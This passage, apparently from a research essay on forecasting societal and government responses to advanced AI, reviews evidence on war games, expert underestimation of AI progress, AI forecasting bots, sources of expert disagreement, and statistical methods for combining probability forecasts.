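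Repeating the game with new players would provide more evidence, and students cost little to recruit. Twenty student groups might be more informative than one group of former ministers, although no one has tested this on AI policy. Organizers would need to list the possible decisions in advance and give every group the same written roles. They would also have to avoid steering players toward an exciting crisis, because that makes the forecast worse even if it improves the exercise.

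In the artists' protest, though, only 29% of the role-plays reached the real outcome. Running more groups also can't correct a mistake in the briefing. Green could describe the parties accurately because they were real people whose aims were known, but the organizers of a game about superintelligence have to guess who will control the system, what it can do and how frightened voters are. Someone may also have to play the AI, and no human player can show what a far more intelligent negotiator would do.

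War games are more promising for near-term disputes. In the spring of 2026, for example, organizers could have assigned players the roles of Anthropic, the White House and the Department of War and asked what would happen if Anthropic released a model with strong hacking abilities. The players would have known the actual parties and their existing quarrel. If organizers ran games like this regularly and recorded the results, they could learn within a year or two whether the method works for AI policy.

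### Experts have underestimated AI

To predict how people and governments will respond to superintelligence, forecasters also need some idea of what AI will be able to do, and most have expected too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved, and the experts had given 24.6%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening so early.

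These errors weren't part of a general tendency to expect slow technological progress, because both groups expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but the typical participant didn't beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

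*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the progress they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

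The 421 people in AI Digest's survey for 2025 came close on several AI benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding benchmark and underestimated it on a cybersecurity one. By 2026, even forecasters who followed AI closely were underestimating its progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one of the predictions made for the year in mid-January already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

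#### How the error affects a response forecast

Take the earlier forecaster who gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance, and a licensing law a 60% chance if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't, or 15% overall. If the forecaster should have given rapid progress a 50% chance, the law's chance becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. The error in the response forecast is the error about progress multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts:

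0.4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points

The error matters most for forecasters who expect governments to react strongly to what AI can do. It hardly matters for those who expect governments to behave much the same whatever AI can do, because their predictions change little with AI's capabilities.

This doesn't mean we should raise every forecast of regulation or protest. Participants in AI Digest's survey predicted AI benchmark results well but expected public concern to grow far more than it did. The forecaster in the example above might also be wrong about politics. If the law has a 20% chance when progress is rapid, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 15%, and the original forecast is right only because two mistakes cancel out. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, even though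 AI improved faster than they expected.

Faster progress can also change what governments do. Governments that expect a capability in 2035 and get it in 2027 won't have a suitable law ready. They may do nothing, or use whatever powers they already have, as the US did with export controls in June 2026. A conditional forecast that specifies what AI can do but not when will miss this difference.

### AI systems as forecasters

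On ordinary questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that professional forecasters beat bots by a large margin in each of four tournaments. The professionals won the next tournament, from January to April 2026, by a narrow margin. Metaculus (2026) tested 173 bots on 297 questions in that tournament. The professionals answered about a third of the questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots.

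In July the Forecasting Research Institute went further with a report titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The same month, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best systems would score about 31 on a scale where the top professionals score 36, and expected them to catch up soon.

ForecastBench's comparison of superforecasters with AI systems has some weaknesses. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems answer new questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically for question difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than political judgment. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has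 an interest in raising these objections, but both limitations are real.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone improved on that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 did worse than the price and none clearly did better, and neither did the superforecasters. On those questions, two forecasters can reach the same score just by staying close to the market price.

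Few tests have used questions about politics or policy. The best so far is in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report on a July survey of 568 political scientists. It compares their forecasts on six possible threats to US democracy with those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). The political scientists' forecasts include a correction for their past pessimism.

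The forecasts were close on some questions. All of them put the chance that habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would be suspended in 2027–2028 at between 4% and 11%. They differed on others. The AI systems gave a 26% to 42% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, compared with 14% from the political scientists and 17% from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 45% chance that the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028, while the other forecasts were all 24% or lower.

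These differences don't show who is more accurate, because two of the six questions run to the end of 2026 and the other four cover 2027–2028. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to June 16 and the Metaculus forecasts to August 11, so Metaculus forecasters also had almost two more months of news.

The AI systems were already useful for finding facts. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign soon after leaving active duty. Preseen and FutureSearch found that a former vice admiral had already done so in January, and gave 100% and 99%. On a question about government contracts for political donors, they again found a case that people had missed. But on four other questions, at least one system gave a high probability because of events that, in Bright Line Watch's view, didn't meet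 the resolution criteria. The systems seem better at finding relevant events than at deciding whether an event counts, and forecasts about AI regulation often depend on that decision.

### Does any of this apply to superintelligence?

The nuclear study is the closest in time span and subject because it covered how governments would handle a dangerous technology over 25 years. But when Tetlock began it, nuclear weapons had existed for more than 40 years. Specialists knew which countries had built them, which had given up, and why, and no one could have had that expertise in 1935, before the weapons existed. Experts on responses to superintelligence may become similarly useful once several governments have dealt with extremely capable AI, but they will have much less evidence to draw on for their first forecasts.

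Forecasters who assume that things will stay roughly as they are build excellent records on ordinary political questions. The same habit may have led superforecasters to give a 2.3% chance to something that AI achieved three years later. A panel that favors people with good records may therefore lean toward predicting little change on the questions where that prediction is most likely to be wrong. Organizers should still prefer forecasters with good records, but they should check how those forecasters did on questions where something dramatic happened.

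The correction for political scientists' pessimism probably shouldn't carry over to AI forecasts either. It comes from forecasts about familiar institutions that had survived many earlier threats. Applying it to LEAP's median forecast of a 50% chance that a government restricts an AI release by 2030 would give 14%, which looks far too low after the events of June 2026.

Green and Armstrong's experiments suggest that panels could improve by listing analogies before giving a number and by role-playing conflicts instead of only thinking about them. But these methods require a definite dispute between known parties, and no one knows what those will be in 2050. A government could use a panel now to identify the disputes that might matter, then run role-plays when one of them is months away.

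No study shows that experts can tell a 20% chance from a 40% one when forecasting something as distant as the response to superintelligence. Planners should therefore prepare for both a strong response and a weak one from people and governments, unless nearly the whole panel, including members who disagree about AI, considers one of them very unlikely.

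## Why do experts disagree about the response?

Suppose one panelist gives a 20% chance that the US will license AI developers by 2035, and another gives 70%. They may know different facts, expect Congress to behave differently, understand the question differently, or want different outcomes. The reason matters because if they disagree only because one of them missed a news story, their disagreement is weak evidence of how unpredictable Congress is.

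### Four sources of disagreement

Differences in information should shrink when panelists share what they know. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same priors (the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence) and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Real panelists never quite meet these conditions, and identical priors are especially doubtful. But the proof suggests that if a gap remains after panelists exchange all their facts and forecasts, they probably disagree about something other than facts.

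LEAP's results are weak evidence that differences in information are not the main cause of disagreement. People in different professions know different things, so if information were the main cause, we would expect their forecasts to differ. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between its four groups of experts (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The evidence is weak because two people in the same profession, such as two economists, can also know different things.

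Panelists can also interpret the same facts differently because they disagree about how institutions behave, as LEAP's panelists did when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model. To find these disagreements, organizers can ask for conditional forecasts that assume the same AI systems, the same accident and the same party in power. If one panelist still says 20% and another says 70%, they disagree about politics. The organizers can then look for an earlier event that the two would forecast differently, such as Congress voting on an AI bill within a year of the next serious accident.

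Experts who know the same things can still give different forecasts if they interpret the question differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up might say 1/6, because they know of only one star. Someone asked whether a star could come up might say 4/6. Organizers can list borderline cases and ask panelists whether each would count, since panelists who disagree about these cases are partly forecasting different events. For the release question, organizers could ask about OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

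Experts' values can also bias their predictions, as when someone who wants a law overestimates its chances. Comparing panelists' wishes with their forecasts can reveal this. In the policy survey by Karger and colleagues, 57.1% of the public favored a job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists, and the public also gave it a higher chance of passing. But the public gave a Manhattan Project for AI a higher chance too, even though fewer of them favored it (44.6% against 55.8%). The gap between the groups' forecasts therefore probably has little to do with what they wanted, though individuals within each group may still have let their wishes influence their forecasts.

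### Splitting the variation in forecasts

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects comes from different expectations about AI itself. They used the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for any outcome Y and any way of sorting cases into groups X:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

E means "the average of". The first term is the average variance inside the groups, and the second is the variance of the groups' averages.

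The economists in the study gave low, middle and high forecasts of GDP growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. They also gave a probability of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of forecasts and worked out what each economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then imagined drawing a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. If S is the scenario and I is the individual forecaster, applying the law twice splits the variance of growth into four parts:

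Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, I] | S)] + E[Var(E[Y | S] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | S] | I])

In order, these parts measure:

- how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario
- how much forecasters disagree about growth within a scenario
- how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
- how much forecasters disagree about which scenario will happen

#### An example with two forecasters

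The paper's appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters, here called C and D:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both are unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

Their average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Because C thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as D does, C gets 80% of the weight in that scenario, and the average growth forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the slower scenario C gets 40% of the weight, and the average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap between the two scenarios is therefore 5.36 points. The four parts are:

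- *Uncertainty within a scenario:* 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47
- *Disagreement within a scenario:* C and D differ by 2 points if progress is rapid and 0.4 if it isn't, which gives 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19
- *Uncertainty about the scenario:* the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, times the squared gap, is 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74
- *Disagreement about the scenario:* 40% and 10% are each 15 points from their average, which gives 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65

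The total is 6.05. C and D disagree more about whether rapid progress will happen than about what it would do.

#### The real economists

This table compares the example with the economists' actual forecasts of growth in 2030:

| Share of the variance | C and D | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 4.9% |
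| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Of the part that comes from disagreement, about 98% (16.1 out of 16.4) is about growth within a given scenario. Economists therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI would affect the economy, and very little about whether it is coming.

The same pattern holds for the paper's other outcomes, and disagreement within scenarios makes up more of the variance over longer periods. For labor force participation in 2050, it makes up 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts.

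Economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. In the example, disagreement about the scenario is multiplied by the squared gap in growth between scenarios. The published figures imply that the economists' gap is only about one percentage point. If it were ten points and nothing else changed, disagreement about the scenario would contribute roughly twice as much as disagreement within scenarios.

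### Is the disagreement about AI after all?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that economists disagree mainly about how fast AI's capabilities will improve. In the forecasts he collected, AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) estimates that the gap between such forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

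Many of these forecasts make very different assumptions about AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who gives the lowest figure, assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year by assuming that AI can do all work within 20 years. But even people who use similar methods can disagree. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a formula like Acemoglu's with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his figure.

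Published models also don't always match what the people who built them expect. The 30% growth figure comes from an Epoch AI model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect growth that high in the US over the next ten years.

Both conclusions could be right about different groups. Cunningham's collection includes models in which AI transforms the economy, so whether that AI arrives matters a great deal. Most of the surveyed economists expect only a modest effect even from AI that surpasses humans at most tasks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views. They also capped growth at 10% in this analysis, so an expert who expected 30% counted as expecting 10%.

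Karger and colleagues' main caveat is that their scenarios were vague. Each scenario combined mental work, such as research and coding, with physical work by robots, so two respondents could picture different systems under the same label. One might also expect AI to go far beyond the threshold for "rapid" while another expected it to barely reach it. Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI, which would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because in their written explanations respondents mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

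LEAP's experts disagreed more, and their disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. For forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2030, Murphy and colleagues attribute 59% of the variation to disagreement. Most forecasters stay close to the long historical record when they forecast GDP growth, but AI-discovered drugs have almost no record. Forecasts of how people and governments will respond also have little history to rely on, so they may look more like the drug forecasts than the GDP forecasts. However, LEAP's analysis doesn't separate scenarios, so we can't tell from it whether experts disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what will follow.

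#### The same analysis for laws

All these results are about the economy or AI in general. No one appears to have published the same split for forecasts of what governments or voters will do, and we can't assume the split would look the same. Karger and colleagues do report that economists with similar views on AI progress disagree about how institutions and regulators will shape the transition.

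The method would work for laws too. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example both gave a licensing law a 15% chance, but for different reasons. If we count passage as 1 and failure as 0, disagreement about the law's chances within each scenario makes up 4.3% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 1.6%. Nearly three-quarters of their disagreement is therefore about politics. The rest of the variance is uncertainty, which is always large for a yes-or-no event that could go either way. A panel would need to ask each forecaster for only three estimates: the chance of rapid progress, the chance of the law with it, and the chance of the law without it.

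### Does discussion narrow the disagreement?

If experts disagree because they have different information, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, both times on risks to humanity rather than on how governments will respond.

The first test was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month, four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed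 the other's views. The two groups have since been about equally accurate on near-term questions, so their records don't show which group to believe.

The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. We would expect this if values influence forecasts that no one will score for decades. But someone who sincerely believes AI will become dangerous only after several more years of progress would also give moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

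#### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. These are the two groups' median answers:

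| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
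| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Almost all of the change came from the concerned group, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Their main disagreements were about:

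- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The last of these is a response forecast. A skeptic may be calm about AI partly because they trust governments and companies to react in time, so two people who seem to disagree about the technology may instead disagree about institutions. The institute doesn't say how much each point contributed to the gap.

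These disagreements reflected broader differences in worldview. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. It also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this trust may not reflect a general habit of thought, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen.

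The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their views. Experts may therefore change their minds together, so a panel's forecasts could shift suddenly after years of stability.

Ordinary panels may respond to discussion better than this one did. The project was small, and its organizers chose people from opposite ends of the debate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs and 24% reported none. Another 41% said the answer was complicated, and some of them said their joint studies had shown when each side's intuition was correct. Unlike people who disagree about extinction by 2100, these scholars could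 test their views with experiments.

Disagreements about how governments will respond are easier to test, because governments make new decisions about AI every few months. An adversarial collaboration on the response to AI could test both sides' predictions against these decisions, and might show which disagreements remain after both sides have seen the same results.

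## How should differing forecasts be combined?

Experts may still disagree after they have shared their evidence and argued for weeks, but people who use their forecasts often want a single number. Take five experts who put the chance that a government will restrict the first public release of an AI system by 2030 at 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Five common rules give five different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
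|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | (5 + 10 + 30 + 60 + 90) / 5 | 39% |
| Median | The middle answer | 30% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest: (10 + 30 + 60) / 3 | 33% |
| Logarithmic pool | Average the log odds, then convert back | 34% |
| Extremized logarithmic pool | Multiply the average log odds by 1.5, then convert back | 27% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. However, one expert can move it a long way. If the expert at 60% reported 100% to promote a law, the mean would rise to 47% while the median would stay at 30%. The trimmed mean is a compromise that ignores only the most extreme answers.

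The logarithmic pool averages the forecasts' log odds. A probability p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so the five answers become −2.94, −2.20, −0.85, 0.41 and 2.20. Their average is −0.68, which converts back to 1 / (1 + e^0.68), or 34%. The step from 5% to 0.1% is large on this scale, because someone who says 0.1% is claiming much stronger evidence. If the lowest expert made that change, the mean would fall by only one point, to 38%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 19%. An answer of exactly 0% would make the pool 0% whatever the others said, so organizers have to replace zeros with some small number, and their choice affects the result. Zeros can be common, as they were in Tetlock's nuclear exercise.

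Almost any of these rules is better than picking one expert at random. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, the typical forecaster did no better than chance across 54 questions, scoring about 0.466 on a version of the Brier score where lower is better and chance gave 0.465. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it. Averaging only the most recent 30% of forecasts removed stale answers and improved the score to 0.276. The platform's full algorithm reached 0.245, which no individual matched. A panel on AI policy would also have a problem with stale answers if it mixed forecasts from before and after the US order of June 2026.

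### Why an average can be too cautious

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss, and each has seen one earlier toss. An expert who saw heads should forecast a 2/3 chance of heads. If both experts saw the same toss land heads, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate tosses land heads, they have more evidence between them than either has alone, so the combined forecast should be 3/4.

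Each expert is perfectly calibrated, because heads comes up two-thirds of the time when they say 2/3. But when the experts saw separate tosses, the average of their forecasts is underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. Heads comes up three-quarters of the time when the average is 2/3, and only a quarter of the time when it is 1/3.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is always miscalibrated if the forecasts differ. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites them and others who found that averages become less confident as the individual forecasts spread out. Each expert stays close to 50% to allow for what they don't know. Averaging keeps all of that caution, even though the group knows more than any one member.

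Extremizing corrects for this by raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which is the same as multiplying the log odds by that power. In the coin example, the odds should go from 2:1 to 3:1, which takes an exponent of about 1.58. The less the experts' evidence overlaps, the larger the exponent should be. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes the extremized logarithmic pool as a state-of-the-art method and cites studies in which extremizing improved real forecasts.

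### When extremizing makes things worse

If both experts saw the same toss, an exponent of 1.58 would turn a correct 2/3 into an overconfident 3/4. Panels on AI policy are probably closer to this case than to the case of separate tosses. LEAP's panelists read much of the same news, such as reports of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. In a Delphi, members' evidence overlaps more after each round, so the final answers need less extremizing than the first.

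Shared errors are a more serious danger. Extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 would have cut the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 to 0.4%, but AI did win gold by then. Extremizing treats agreement as a sign that forecasters have separate evidence, but these forecasters may have agreed because they all expected slow progress.

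Individual overconfidence is another reason for restraint. *Forecast combinations* notes that averaging overconfident experts' forecasts can improve calibration by making the combined forecast more cautious. The political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch were overconfident.

Extremizing also usually treats 50% as the neutral starting point. Suppose governments restrict releases in about 10% of comparable situations, and the five experts all started from that figure. Their combined 34% means their evidence raised the probability, and if that evidence came from separate sources, the combined forecast should be even higher. Moving the log odds 1.5 times as far from 10% gives 52%, compared with 27% when the starting point is 50%.

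*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) confirms that extremizing doesn't always improve a forecast. But in its mathematical model, an average needs extremizing more often than not if the forecasters have different amounts of information. This is a stronger reason to extremize across many varied questions than on a single question about superintelligence.

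With enough past forecasts, organizers can estimate the correction instead of guessing it. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average forecast through a curve with two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. If both are 2, the five experts' 39% becomes 34%. Unequal values can also correct a bias in one direction. With α = 4 and β = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 53% and one of 50% becomes 19%. Little's correction for political scientists' pessimism had a similar shape. Extremizing can't produce that shape with any exponent, because it always leaves 50% unchanged. But Little had 69 resolved events, and no panel has a comparable record for government responses to AI.

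### Cooke's performance weights

The rules so far treat the experts equally. Roger Cooke's method uses their answers to test questions, for which each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe two scores:

- *Calibration* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For example, such an expert would miss the truth with two or more of ten 90% ranges about 26% of the time, but would miss with five or more only 0.16% of the time. Cooke's full test also checks whether the truth falls above and below the middle estimates equally often.
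- *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles a typical score.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but experts with calibration below a cut-off get no weight. The cut-off stops experts from making up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges. The organizers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

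Here is how it might work for the five experts, with invented scores and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Forecast | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.0 | 43% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0 |

The combined forecast is 0.43 × 10 + 0.57 × 30 = 21%. Three of the five experts have no influence on it, which is typical. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level.

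#### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Performance weights nearly always do well on the questions used to set them. They beat equal weights on those questions in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions they want forecast, so they usually check the weights by cross-validation, which means setting them with some of the test questions and checking the result on the rest.

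The early results were mixed. Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight. But removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, and the weighted forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The method therefore always gives too much weight to whoever was wrong about the missing question.

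When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, performance-weighted forecasts scored higher than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49. The score multiplies calibration by information, and the performance-weighted forecasts did better on information because their ranges were much narrower. They were slightly less reliable, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, against 0.54 for equal weights.

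Most of the apparent benefit of weighting experts by performance came from combining their full ranges instead of averaging their single best guesses. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted forecast. When the experts' full ranges were combined with equal weights, the error was only about 13% larger than with performance weights.

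Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences in skill might be luck. They shuffled the experts' answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. In 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about one panel in five.

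There is good evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others, and moderate evidence that Cooke's weights make use of this difference. Cooke designed both the method and the score that most of these tests use, so more independent tests would help. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

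### Which test questions would suit a panel on AI policy?

Cooke's method has already been used on some political questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists studies of geopolitics, terrorism, political violence and food prices after Brexit. The political violence panel had 16 experts and 21 test questions, but it came second to last when the 49 panels were ranked by the calibration of their best expert. Performance weights helped most on panels with at least one very well-calibrated expert, so they may help less in politics than in volcanology.

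For forecasts of responses to AI, the test questions should be about how people react, not just about existing laws. Organizers could ask for ranges on questions like these:

- How many days will pass between the next widely reported AI security incident and the first binding government order about it?
- By how many points will support for AI regulation change in the next round of an established poll?
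- How many members of a legislative committee will vote for a certain AI bill?
- In a past case with the names removed, how many months after the first deaths did the government suspend a drug or an aircraft model?

The first three might have answers within months, and the fourth has one already. Organizers should include some cases where a government acted suddenly, so that panelists can't do well just by predicting delay. They should also ask about several countries, because the answers to ten questions about one US administration wouldn't be independent.

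Cooke and colleagues say that organizers often spend more time agreeing on the best set of questions than producing them, and recommend having someone on the team who knows the subject well. Organizers who doubt that skill at predicting reactions to today's AI carries over to superintelligence could limit the weights' influence by averaging the performance-weighted and equally weighted forecasts. In the five-expert example, this gives (21 + 39) / 2 = 30%.

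### Using predictions of other people's answers

Another way to find knowledgeable people is to ask everyone to predict how the others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

In the standard example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict what share of others will say yes. Most people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. If 65% say yes and the average prediction was 75%, then "no" gets 35% of the votes instead of the expected 25%. The correct answer, "no", is therefore surprisingly popular.

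MIT News reports that in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. Those questions all had answers that some people might already know. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on future events: football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The method did slightly better than others when applied to predictions from people who had shown expertise on an objective test.

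For the release question, the experts at 60% and 90% would vote yes and the other three would vote no. If the panel had expected only 25% to vote yes, the actual 40% would make "yes" surprisingly popular, and the method would predict a restriction even though most of the panel thinks one unlikely. That prediction could be right if the two yes voters have inside information, such as having seen a draft order. But the same pattern appears when a minority holds an unusual theory and knows that others reject it. No one has inside information about how governments will respond to superintelligence, so a surprisingly popular answer to that question is much weaker evidence than one to the question about Pennsylvania.

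By the same logic, Caviola and Saad's forecast that 60% of citizens will believe in digital minds should be higher, because each of their four expert groups underestimated the answer its own members would give. But these underestimates were small enough to be due to chance.

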